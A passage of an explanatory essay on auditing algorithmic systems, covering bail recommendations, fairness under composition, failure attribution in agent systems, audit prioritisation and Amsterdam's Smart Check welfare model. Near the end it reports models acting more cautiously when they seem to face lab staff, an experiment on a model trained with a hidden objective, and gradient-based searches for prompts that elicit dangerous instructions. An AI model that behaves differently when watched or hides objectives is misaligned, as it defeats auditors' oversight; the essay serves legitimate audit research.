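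Because the scoring method stayed the same, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) could study the effect of the recommendation itself. It compared defendants who scored below 14 with those who scored 14 or more, before and after the law, in about 142,000 cases. The recommendation raised the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races were released without money bail at similar rates. Afterwards, the rate in this group was 10 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants.

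Most of this gap came from differences between judges rather than from individual judges treating defendants of different races differently. When Albright allowed for each judge's own response to the law, the racial difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants tended to follow the recommendation less. These elected judges may have felt that the recommendation gave them less political protection in racially mixed areas. But this pattern in who followed the recommendation was no longer statistically significant once Albright accounted for whether a county was rural, so the explanation remains uncertain.

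The law also required judges to consider the risk level, and some had not done so before. In a later version of the study, Albright (2025) therefore reduced the estimated effect of the recommendation in borderline cases from about 50 percent to between 30 and 40 percent. The figures for each race may also partly reflect judges considering the risk level for the first time, rather than the effect of the recommendation itself.

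Judges overrode the recommendation so often that its effect in court was much smaller than its design implied. The American Constitution Society (2018) calculated that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed it. The rate actually rose by 4 points, from 63 to 67 percent.

An auditor who examined only the software would have found that it gave the same recommendation for the same score. Albright could find the gap because the court data recorded the basis for the recommendation, the judge's decision and the defendant's race for each case. A lender would need equivalent records to check whether its branches overrule scores more readily for some applicants than for others.

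### How sound parts can make a faulty whole

Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento proved in *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) that components which are fair in isolation can form an unfair system, so testing every part separately is not enough.

Suppose the lender uses two filters, a fraud check and a credit score, and approves only applicants who pass both. Each filter passes half of group A and half of group B:

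| Group | Pass fraud check | Pass credit score | Pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 25% |

In group A the same people pass both filters, perhaps because both depend heavily on the length of credit history. In group B passing one filter is unrelated to passing the other, so the share who pass both is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Out of 1,000 applicants from each group, the lender approves 500 from A and 250 from B.

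New York's impact ratio would be 1 for either filter alone, because each selects the two groups at the same rate. For the whole process, it would be 0.25 ÷ 0.50 = 0.5. In a more extreme case, everyone in group B who passed the fraud check would fail the credit score, and the lender would approve nobody from that group.

If a group passes the two filters at rates *p* and *q*, the share that passes both can be anything from the larger of 0 and *p* + *q* − 1 up to the smaller of *p* and *q*. An auditor who knows only the separate rates cannot narrow this range, and so has to follow the same applicants through both filters or measure the final result.

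Dwork and Ilvento also consider systems that compete for the same person's attention. Suppose an employer bids the same amount to show a job advertisement to every qualified person, but a grocery company bids more to reach new parents. New parents will then see the job advertisement less often, although the employer treated them like everyone else. Auditing the employer's bids alone would not reveal the cause.

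Combinations can also hide a fault. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers found that their software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected what they believed was the underlying cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper compiler bug. That bug then began to affect users. It appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on.

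Such interactions make it hard to assign a failure to one part. According to *Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021), the steps of real pipelines interact in complex ways and their combined effects can be hard to predict or debug, so engineers need to track provenance across the whole pipeline. With such a record, the lender could see that its approval rate for group B fell on the day it introduced the fraud check, even though neither filter had changed since.

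### Counts across many failures

Large collections of failures may show which parts of a system fail most often. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) reviewed one of the longest such records, about a decade of outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. They classified each outage by whether it was specific to machine learning and whether it arose from spreading the work across many computers. Most had little to do with machine learning and more to do with the distributed system around it.

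Anthropic's three faults five years later fit this pattern. But the Google review covers a single pipeline from before the era of chatbots. It is good evidence about what interrupts a service, because it counts outages. If a model predicts the wrong quantity, as the health-cost model did, the pipeline can run for years without an outage, so the review is poor evidence about what makes a service's decisions wrong.

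Surveys of data leakage find a different kind of fault, in which a model is developed or tested with information it would not have in real use. For example, the lender might accidentally include the number of debt-collection letters sent to each borrower as a feature. This number predicts default extremely well in old records because the lender sends the letters after people stop paying, but a new applicant has received none.

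In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan collected reports of leakage from 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. They also reexamined research on predicting civil wars, where complex models had appeared much better than older statistical methods. After they corrected the errors, the advantage largely disappeared.

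The count shows that leakage is widespread, but not what proportion of models have it. Kapoor and Narayanan gathered papers in which somebody had already found a problem, not a random sample of all papers, so a field could appear to have no leakage because nobody had looked for it. Their cases also come from science, where other researchers can often obtain the data and repeat the analysis. Outsiders can seldom do this with a company's loan model.

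### Locating failures in agent systems

When several AI agents work together, the cause of a failure may be in one agent, in the instructions that divide the work, or in the messages between agents. Mert Cemri and colleagues read about 150 records of such systems at work for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) and identified 14 kinds of failure. They sorted them into three groups:

- Design and specification: an agent ignores its role, repeats steps or does not know when to stop. This group made up a little over 40 percent of the failures.
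- Coordination: agents withhold information, ignore one another's messages or drift away from the task. About a third of the failures were of this kind.
- Checking: the system stops too early or verifies its result badly. This group made up the remaining fifth or so.

These shares are the closest thing to a count of agent failures by component, but they depend on which systems and tasks the researchers chose. They also group failures by kind, which does not always identify the part an engineer should repair. If an agent repeats a step, the cause could be unclear instructions, a weak model or software that deleted the earlier result.

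Shaokun Zhang and colleagues tried to identify the exact step that caused each failure in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). They define the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success:

*t*\* = the smallest *t* for which correcting step *t* makes the task succeed

Suppose one of the lender's agents misreads a payslip at step 3, and a second agent approves the wrong figure at step 8. Correcting either step would have prevented the failure, so the definition places its origin at step 3, the earlier one. The lender might still do better to improve the second agent, because a good checker would catch other mistakes too. The definition helps locate the origin of an error, but choosing a repair requires a separate judgement.

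Zhang and colleagues collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, had people mark the decisive errors, and asked language models to find them. The best method named the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases but the right step in only 14.2 percent, though newer models would probably do better. Identifying the responsible agent is easier than finding the step where it went wrong, and an engineer usually needs to know both.

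Chaduvula and colleagues used a less demanding method, marking the rules that agents broke in each run. They found that agents lost track of the task's state more often in failed runs, which gives engineers a place to look first. But losing track may not have caused the failures, since an agent may lose track because an earlier step has already gone wrong.

### Why published cases do not give base rates

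Counts of published failures probably overstate the share of faults that arise in the parts of a system outsiders can observe. Suppose a system has had 50 faults in its serving software and 50 in its choice of targets. If outsiders notice and publish 60 percent of the first kind and 4 percent of the second, serving software will account for 30 of the 32 published cases (94 percent) but only half of the faults.

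The failures above differ greatly in how easy they were to notice. Anyone reading Grok's posts could see that something was wrong, and Claude's users complained about its answers before Anthropic knew the cause. But a patient who was never offered extra care had no reason to suspect that a prediction of health costs was responsible. Researchers found that fault only by comparing the scores and illnesses of many patients.

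Companies also miss faults in their own systems. Underwood (2021), in *ML Outage Fable*, warns that model quality is hard to monitor and that many incidents therefore first become known in public. So company records are incomplete too, particularly for faults that never cause a public complaint.

Some decisions prevent anyone from finding out whether they were wrong. McKay observes that a judge who releases a defendant may later learn it was a mistake, but a judge who keeps someone in jail never learns whether that person would have returned for trial. Lenders have the same problem, so their records will contain more evidence of excessive leniency than of excessive strictness.

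Companies also choose which failures to explain and how. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic wrote the main accounts of their own incidents after those incidents had become public. Their reports contain technical details that nobody else could have supplied, but each company had an interest in presenting the fault as limited and already repaired. Anthropic's report is the easiest to assess because it gives dates, error rates and the mechanism of the compiler bug. xAI's explanation of an unauthorised change does not identify the person responsible or the weakness that allowed it.

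The evidence supports the conclusion that serious faults can arise in any of these parts, and that a test of one part can easily miss a fault in another. It does not support estimates of how many failures begin in each part, such as 40 percent in the data, and an auditor deciding which parts to examine should not rely on such figures.

A lender could estimate how often some failures occur in its own system by drawing 300 past decisions at random and tracing each from the application to the letter. If it found no routing or data-entry errors, it could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of its decisions contained an error of either kind that this check would detect. But the lender could learn nothing from this sample about a badly chosen target, because every decision based on that target would look correct.

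## How should an auditor choose which parts to examine?

An auditor with two or three weeks cannot examine all nine parts of the lender's system closely. Auditors are usually advised to look hardest where the risk is greatest, which they have to estimate before looking. A workable approach is to start from one specific claim or harm, test the whole system, and then spend each day on the part where closer examination is likely to expose the most wrong decisions.

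### A procedure in six steps

Suppose a charity complains that the lender underrates applicants over 60. An auditor could proceed like this:

1. State the claim or harm so that evidence could refute it. "The system is unfair" is too vague. "Borrowers over 60 default less often over two years than younger borrowers with the same score" is testable.
2. Map the parts and who controls each. At the lender, engineers chose the target variable, a credit agency supplies some of the data, a risk manager sets the threshold, and branch managers run the human review.
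3. Test the whole system, from application to final decision.
4. Rank the parts by how much an examination is likely to find.
5. Examine the parts at the top of the ranking.
6. Revise the ranking after each result, and stop when the time runs out.

Public audit offices give similar advice about the first two steps. Those of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK wrote a joint white paper on machine learning. Beckstrom, its Norwegian co-author, suggests in *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* that auditors first ask whether there is a clear goal. The UK's NAO adds that a model's developers are almost never its owners within the decision-making process. Developers tend to optimise a numerical measure of performance, and owners may never tell them what else matters. An auditor should therefore interview the two groups separately and compare their accounts of what the system is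 for.

The US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Framework* tells auditors to map a system by tracing the programme's goals through to its technical specifications, components and test plans. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) instead uses a model of the system's life cycle as the map, which the auditor and the audited company share so that both know in advance what the audit will cover. It then uses a risk assessment to narrow the audit to the main ethical concerns.

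Much of this guidance takes the form of a checklist. A newer catalogue from the NAO and five other audit offices sets out expectations for every stage, from governance to live operation. Covering every stage helps a public body prepare for an audit, but it doesn't show an auditor with 13 days what to leave out.

### SMACTR

The best-known framework for organising an audit from start to finish is SMACTR, which Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, designed for companies that want to check their own products before launch. The name comes from its five stages:

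| Stage | What the auditors do |
|---|---|
| Scoping | Clarify the system's purpose and consider whom it could harm, with little contact with the system itself |
| Mapping | Identify the people and components involved, and begin listing how the system could fail |
| Artifact collection | Gather records such as datasheets and model cards, and note which are missing |
| Testing | Test the likeliest and most serious failures |
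| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles, update the list of risks, and plan repairs |

Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with two invented products. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. During mapping, before any testing, auditors can see that the booth might exclude people who express emotion differently, such as some autistic people. The company could launch the booth after collecting more varied training photos and letting customers choose whether to use smile detection. The other product screens reports of child abuse, where a missed case can end in a death and a false alarm can separate a family. The audit might lead the company to cancel that project.

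SMACTR's main strength is that auditors use a list of possible failures to guide the testing, then revise the list based on the results. However, Raji and colleagues acknowledge that these auditors, as employees, share an interest with the company they are checking. An outside auditor can follow the same stages but has less access. The framework also leaves others to choose which systems to audit, and it ranks risks only as high, middle or low.

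### Testing the whole system first

Components that work well separately can produce an unfair result together, so the charity's complaint would remain unsettled even if every component passed its tests. The EDPB (2024), the EU's board of data protection authorities, describes end-to-end audits in a checklist for AI auditing. These audits concentrate on what happens before and after the model runs. The EDPB warns that a system may work inefficiently or harmfully even if its model is highly accurate.

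A test of the whole system also narrows the search. If borrowers over 60 default less often than their scores imply, the problem likely lies in the target, data, features or model. If the scores are equally accurate for all ages but the lender still refuses older applicants more often than others with the same score, the auditor should look at what happens after scoring, starting with the human review.

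For part of this test, the auditor can trace a random sample of past decisions. If a fault affects a share *p* of decisions, the chance that *n* random decisions include at least one affected case is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a fault that affects 1 percent of decisions, 299 decisions give a 95 percent chance, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Rarer faults need much larger samples:

| Share of decisions affected | Decisions needed for a 95 percent chance |
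|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The required sample size is roughly 3 divided by the share of affected files. This assumes that the auditor draws the sample, because a lender that picks the files can leave out those that reflect badly on it. It also assumes that the auditor recognises the fault in every affected file. If the auditor recognises it only half the time, the sample has to grow from 299 files to 598.

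A precise complaint can greatly reduce the number of decisions an auditor needs to examine. Suppose a fault affects 1 percent of all decisions, all of them about applicants over 60, who make up 5 percent of applicants. The fault then affects one in five decisions about that group, so a random sample of 14 of those decisions gives the same 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once. Estimating how common the fault is, or comparing two age groups, takes more cases.

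### Scoring the ways a system could fail

Engineers often rank risks with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method common in aerospace and medical devices. A team lists the ways each part could fail and rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. It then multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number. Raji and colleagues knew of nobody before them who had used FMEA to examine the ethical risks of large AI products.

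For the lender, a team might produce these scores:

| Part | Possible fault | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target variable | Misses defaults after the twelfth month | 8 | 5 | 8 | 320 |
| Human review | Officers overrule scores inconsistently | 6 | 6 | 7 | 252 |
| Training data | Wrong incomes for some past borrowers | 7 | 6 | 5 | 210 |
| Threshold | Nobody adjusted it for the new model | 7 | 4 | 4 | 112 |
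| Model code | Calculates some scores wrongly | 6 | 2 | 3 | 36 |

The list is useful because the team has to imagine specific failures, and the people who work with a part usually know how it goes wrong. The products of the ratings are much less useful. As Quality Digest explains, the ratings are subjective and show only an order, so multiplying them is mathematically invalid. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad.

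This can reverse the ranking. In the table, a fault in the human review has a likelihood rating of 6 and a fault in the target has a 5, so multiplying the ratings counts the first as 1.2 times as likely. Suppose the team's own records show that faults rated 6 are five times as common as those rated 5. If the team replaced the likelihood ratings with 5 and 1 and kept the other ratings, the human review would score 6 × 7 × 5 = 210 and the target 8 × 8 × 1 = 64. The human review would move to the top even though the team's judgments hadn't changed.

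Multiplying the ratings can also rank a severe fault below a moderate one. A fault with a severity of 10 and ratings of 2 for likelihood and detection gets 40 points, while a fault with three ratings of 4 gets 64. The effect of a one-point disagreement also depends on the other two ratings. Adding one point to the likelihood of a target fault raises its product by 64, but adding one point to the difficulty of detecting a code fault raises that product by only 12.

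Manufacturers have known about these problems for years. *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) criticised the practice of working on whichever problem has the largest number. According to Sensemore, which offers an online FMEA calculator, the car industry's newer handbook has teams look up the three ratings together in a table instead of multiplying them, so that low ratings elsewhere cannot cancel out a high severity.

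FMEA gives priority to faults that are hard to detect, which makes sense for a manufacturer because those faults will reach customers. But an auditor may spend a week looking for such a fault and not find it, so an auditor's ranking also needs to include the chance of finding each fault and the time the search will take.

### Ranking by wrong decisions found per day

An alternative is to estimate how many wrong decisions each day of work is likely to expose:

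value per day = chance of a fault × decisions harmed × chance of finding it ÷ days needed

Here are invented estimates for the same five parts, with the harm counted per 10,000 decisions:

| Part | Chance of a fault | Decisions harmed | Chance of finding it | Days | Value per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target variable | 0.2 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 4 | 45 |
| Threshold | 0.1 | 500 | 0.9 | 1 | 45 |
| Training data | 0.3 | 400 | 0.6 | 8 | 9 |
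| Human review | 0.4 | 300 | 0.5 | 10 | 6 |
| Model code | 0.05 | 600 | 0.5 | 6 | 2.5 |

The threshold has moved from fourth place to joint first because the auditor can check it in a day. Human review has dropped from second to fourth. It is the part most likely to have a fault, but the auditor would need to spend ten days holding interviews and reading case files for an even chance of finding the fault.

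A 13-day audit has exactly enough time for the target, the threshold and the data. The auditor should start with the threshold, since it takes one day and the result may change the rest of the plan. With only 12 days, the auditor would do slightly better to examine the target and the data than to go straight down the list. Those two take all 12 days and have an expected yield of 252 wrong decisions. Going down the list means examining the target, the threshold and the code, which takes 11 days and has an expected yield of 240.

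The estimates are guesses, and the auditor should find out which of them affect the order:

| Changed assumption | New value per day | New order |
|---|---|---|
| The lender has no payment records after the twelfth month, so the chance of finding a target fault falls to 0.1 | Target: 5 | Threshold, data, human review, target, code |
| A good log of overruled scores cuts the work on human review to 4 days | Human review: 15 | Target and threshold, human review, data, code |
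| Engineers have just rewritten the code, so the chance of a fault in it rises to 0.5 | Code: 25 | Target and threshold, code, data, human review |

In the last case, the auditor should examine the code instead of the data. In general, the target and the threshold are fairly secure in the lead, because either would still be ahead of the data, by 22.5 to 18, if its figure were halved and the data's were doubled. The order of data and human review is much less certain, and an auditor who is unsure could spend half a day on each before choosing.

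Results should change the estimates. If the whole-system test shows that scores overstate the risk of borrowers over 60, the auditor might raise the chance of a target fault from 0.2 to 0.6, which triples its value to 135. If the one-day check of the threshold finds nothing, the chance of a fault there falls from 10 percent to about 1 percent:

(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.011

A second, equally good check would then be worth only about 5 wrong decisions, so the auditor should move on.

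This method counts every wrong decision equally, although wrongly refusing someone a loan for urgent repairs may do more harm than wrongly approving a loan for a holiday. The auditor can give some decisions more weight, but should publish the weights. A more serious problem is that the method favours parts that are easy to examine. The missing payment records in the table above moved the target from joint first to fourth, so a lender could steer an auditor away from a part by keeping poor records of it. An auditor who drops a part for this reason should report the missing records as a finding.

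The chance of a fault is the hardest figure to estimate, especially since published reports of failures do not show how often each part fails. Development records, recent changes, complaints and the whole-system test are better guides because they concern the lender being audited.

### Components, organisations and goals

Component tests are repeatable, and when one fails, engineers know what to repair. An auditor can run the same thousand applications through a scoring model twice, get the same scores, and give another auditor everything needed to repeat the test. HSToday reports that GAO's framework calls for checking each component's performance separately before checking the system as a whole.

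Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that component tests invite "abstraction errors", which are wrong conclusions about a whole system drawn from only a part or a simplified version of it. They argue that the risks at companies developing the most capable AI models come from interactions between digital systems, computing hardware and governance, and that a model can cause harm even if the company uses it only internally. They therefore want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its information security and how it makes decisions about safety.

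Raji and colleagues quote an earlier paper that uses the term "abstraction error" for treating fairness as a property of technology apart from its social context. On that view, even a perfect measurement of the lender's error rates would not show whether its lending was fair.

The objection to organisation-wide audits is that they depend more on judgement. Two auditors who interview the same managers about how carefully the company handles risk may reach different conclusions, and neither can rerun the interviews. Brundage and colleagues accept that a single audit may concentrate on one area, provided that audits collectively cover the rest. Auditors can therefore still test single components, as long as they limit their conclusions to what they tested. An auditor who has tested only the lender's threshold can say that it is sound, but not whether the lender treats older people fairly.

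Other critics think auditors should question the goal itself. A system can meet its owner's specification even when the goal behind it is harmful or impossible. Critics often raise this problem with fraud prediction, because the records show whom officials investigated and what they concluded, not who committed fraud.

Auditors have no mandate to decide which values a city or a bank should pursue, but its goals also depend on factual beliefs, which auditors can check. GAO asks auditors to find out whether an AI system works more effectively, economically and equitably than the conventional method. An auditor can also ask who approved the goal and whether the people affected had a say. These checks mostly require documents and interviews, so they take little enough effort to do at the start.

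### What Amsterdam checked before its Smart Check trial

Amsterdam's Smart Check is a good test of these positions because the city examined it thoroughly and then opened it to journalists. The software was meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation, a job caseworkers did. The city wanted fewer investigations and a higher share that found something wrong. It had good reason, since investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing.

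According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Amsterdam trained its welfare model on 3,400 past investigations. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a readable type of model, whose 15 features left out gender, nationality and age. The city consulted its data protection officer, a personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, all of which approved. Its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists assessments of data protection, human rights and information security, and says the city relied on the audit framework of the Netherlands Court of Audit.

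The city also tested for bias, which required it to decide what bias meant. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
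| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last, so an audit has to begin with a precise claim. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

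To correct the bias, engineers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to cases that had deserved investigation if the person had a non-Western nationality, and more weight if the nationality was Western. They did the reverse for cases that had not deserved investigation. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups. It was also 20 percent more accurate than the caseworkers in internal tests.

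These tests did not compare full-time parents with other applicants, and Lighthouse Reports found that the correction had widened the difference between the two groups. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes. The number of such combinations grows so quickly with each added characteristic that no city could test them all.

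### What the live trial showed

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. The Pulitzer Center reports that the model flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men. The city ended the project in November, after spending roughly 500,000 euros on it plus 35,000 for Deloitte.

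The evidence for the reversal is weaker than it sounds, because 1,600 applications are not many for comparing groups. If the model had wrongly flagged 72 of 800 men and 88 of 800 women, the rate for women would have been 22 percent higher, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. The Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the trial, which would have left no caseworker decisions to compare it with directly.

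The excess of flagged applications has a likelier explanation. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. The city sent every application that scored above 0.56 for investigation. Suppose that a score of 0.56 meant a 56 percent chance in training data where half the cases deserved investigation, and that only 7 percent of real applications did. The odds for an applicant at the threshold would then have been:

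(0.56 ÷ 0.44) × (0.07 ÷ 0.93) ≈ 0.096

That is a chance of about 9 percent. The calculation is rough because nobody knows exactly how many real applications deserved investigation, but an auditor could have done it in an afternoon before the trial. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was probably too low and that the city could easily have raised it. Lighthouse Reports found no such simple explanation for the reversed bias.

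Examining two components carefully, the data and the threshold, might therefore have prevented part of the failure. The bias test on old cases was precise but gave false reassurance about new ones, a kind of mistake that Brundage and colleagues describe. Only a trial of the whole system on new applications could show that the reassurance was false. The city deserves credit for running one on a limited scale and acting on the result. Its register entry for the system, last changed in September 2025, marks it as out of use but still includes the claim that the model can judge applications better than staff.

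### Would an audit of the goal have stopped it?

The city's Participation Council, which includes welfare recipients and their advocates, objected to Smart Check's goal well before the trial. In March 2022 it asked the city to stop, arguing that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate.

An auditor could have checked this argument with simple arithmetic. Suppose a good model catches 80 percent of fraudulent applications and wrongly flags 10 percent of honest ones. Out of 1,000 applications, 30 are fraudulent, and the model catches 24. It also flags 97 of the 970 honest applicants, so about four out of five people it flags have done nothing wrong. The city was also looking for serious errors, which would improve these figures somewhat, but it would still have had to explain why finding those cases justified investigating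 so many other people.

An auditor could also have found that the city had not asked its elected representatives to vote on Smart Check. Council member Elisabeth IJmker told reporters that she and her colleagues heard about the project only in the month the trial was due to start, and that officials were simply informing them. Checking who had approved the project would have taken a day or two, compared with years of technical work.

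Auditing a system's goal also means examining the alternative to the system. When the city dropped the Smart Check software, it went back to relying on caseworkers, who had wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often than others in the city's own tests. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that returning to caseworkers was also a decision. De Zwart wanted a more radical change of goal and asked why the city did not build software to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied.

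## What access does an auditor need to examine each part?

An auditor who can only submit applications and read the results can find many faults in the lender's model, but few in its goal, training data or human review. To examine those, the auditor needs documents, records and conversations with staff.

With black-box access, an auditor submits inputs and observes outputs. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's internals, such as its weights. Outside-the-box access lets the auditor consult sources beyond the model, including documents, data, logs and staff.

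### Matching parts to access

The table gives one possible fault for each part of the lender's system, the access an auditor would need to find it, and a comparable fault in a language model.

| Part | Possible fault | Access needed | Comparable case in a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business goal | The lender earns most from borrowers who struggle to repay | Documents and interviews | The company wants longer chats, whether or not they help users: documents and interviews |
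| Target variable | Defaults after the twelfth month do not count | Documents, plus later payment records to measure the harm | A reward signal favours flattery: outputs reveal the flattery, training records its cause |
| Training data | Some past borrowers have wrong incomes | The data and the original payslips | Test questions appear in the training data: the data |
| Features | Age affects the score | Inputs and outputs | The user's stated opinion changes the answer: inputs and outputs |
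| Model | The score drops sharply for a rare combination of features | Inputs and outputs if the auditor suspects the combination; internals help to search for it | A rare phrase switches off the model's refusals: the same, but internals help more |
| Threshold | The lender kept 600 after replacing the model | Settings history and repayment records | A safety filter blocks harmless questions: inputs and outputs |
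| Refusal letter | It gives a reason that did not lower the score | Inputs and outputs, including letters | Written reasoning omits what influenced the answer: inputs and outputs, if the company shows the full text |
| Human review | Officers overrule scores more readily for some applicants | Logs and interviews | Staff approve an agent's actions without checking them: logs and observation |
| Log | Some refusals have no entry | The log and an outside count, such as the credit agency's bills | The log omits the system prompt: the log and the serving software |

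Inputs and outputs may reveal a fault without revealing which part causes it. Suppose a tester sees only approvals and refusals, and notices that the lender has become stricter. The lender may have raised the threshold from 600 to 620, or retrained the model so that everyone scores 20 points lower. Either change leads to the same refusals, so test applications cannot distinguish them. An auditor with access to the settings file could quickly tell which change was made by checking the threshold.

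An auditor may also need access from several companies because, as Diakopoulos points out, a deployer may rely on a model from another developer. If the lender bought its model, it could open all its own records and still be unable to show an auditor the training data.

### The case for black-box testing

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit because it gives concrete evidence about the system being audited. Black-box access works with any kind of model, lets the auditor look for problems before they harm anyone, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. Tests are also easy to repeat, since an auditor can send a thousand pairs of applications to the lender's model as easily as ten.

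Black-box testing also gives the auditor more independence, because the auditor chooses the inputs, while the company usually has a lot of influence over which documents the auditor reads.

Cen and Alur also consider the results guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. This is reasonable for a loan model, provided the auditor is testing the one in use, but less certain for language models. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes an experiment in which the non-profit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the person appeared to be an AI lab employee. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce,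 says this is no longer visible in newer models.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it does not appear to detect a test. Steinhardt objects that sampling real conversations cannot reveal new problems before they happen. An auditor probably needs both samples to check that the tests were realistic and tests to cover situations that have not yet occurred.

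### Why black-box access may not be enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues for deeper access. Much of its argument concerns adversarial attacks, interpretability and fine-tuning, which either work better with access to a model's internals or require it.

An adversarial attack is a search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changing one token in a 20-token prompt would make a model give dangerous instructions. If the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about a million prompts to try (20 × 50,000). An auditor with the model's weights can calculate a gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each part of the input. The auditor can use one such calculation to roughly rank all million changes, then test the few hundred most promising.

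Auditors can use interpretability tools, such as those that describe a model's activations, to find possible faults that nobody had thought to test for. Diakopoulos explains that an auditor with the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples, to check whether further training would undermine its guardrails. An auditor cannot determine this through ordinary conversations with the model. The check matters most if the company plans to let people download the model, because users could then fine-tune it themselves.

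The model's internals matter less when auditing the lender. If the model is additive, the auditor should still ask for its curves, but if it consists of thousands of decision trees, reading them would take far longer than running test applications.

The two papers are compatible, since a minimum level of access can be necessary without being sufficient. How much access an audit needs depends on the claim being tested. A black-box test can show that a model treats two otherwise identical applicants differently. Black-box testing gives much weaker evidence that a language model will never do something, because the auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

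### Do auditors find more with deeper access?

In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it failed. This result fits the argument for deeper access, but four teams is a very small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. The successful teams also had both the weights and the data, so the experiment can't show how much each helped.

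A real assessment from 2026 also lets us compare what a company told the public with what an evaluator learned from its private records. In August Anthropic published a risk report that described AI as speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), with a central estimate just below 2 and a figure above 2 considered plausible. The non-profit evaluator METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but "about 2" would have been more informative.

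The private data also affected the judgement of risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR then made its own estimate of the speed-up. Between 12 August and 29 October, it received internal training measurements and test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

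| Evidence | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 times, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same scores under other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Values that would not have surprised METR | 1.3 or 3 times |
| Informal staff polls about their own work | About 12 times |

More access helped METR understand what lay behind the scores, but it did not make the answer precise. One researcher, for example, said that AI's help had led staff to try far more ideas, since each used to take a day or two of work. The polls show that relying on interviews alone can mislead an auditor, since people can work much faster while the company's models improve only somewhat faster. An experiment that takes an hour to prepare may still have to wait for a long training run.

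METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models, so it lacked the access that Cen and Alur regard as the minimum. This mattered little, because talking to a model reveals little about how fast a company is building the next one.

### Four levels of assurance

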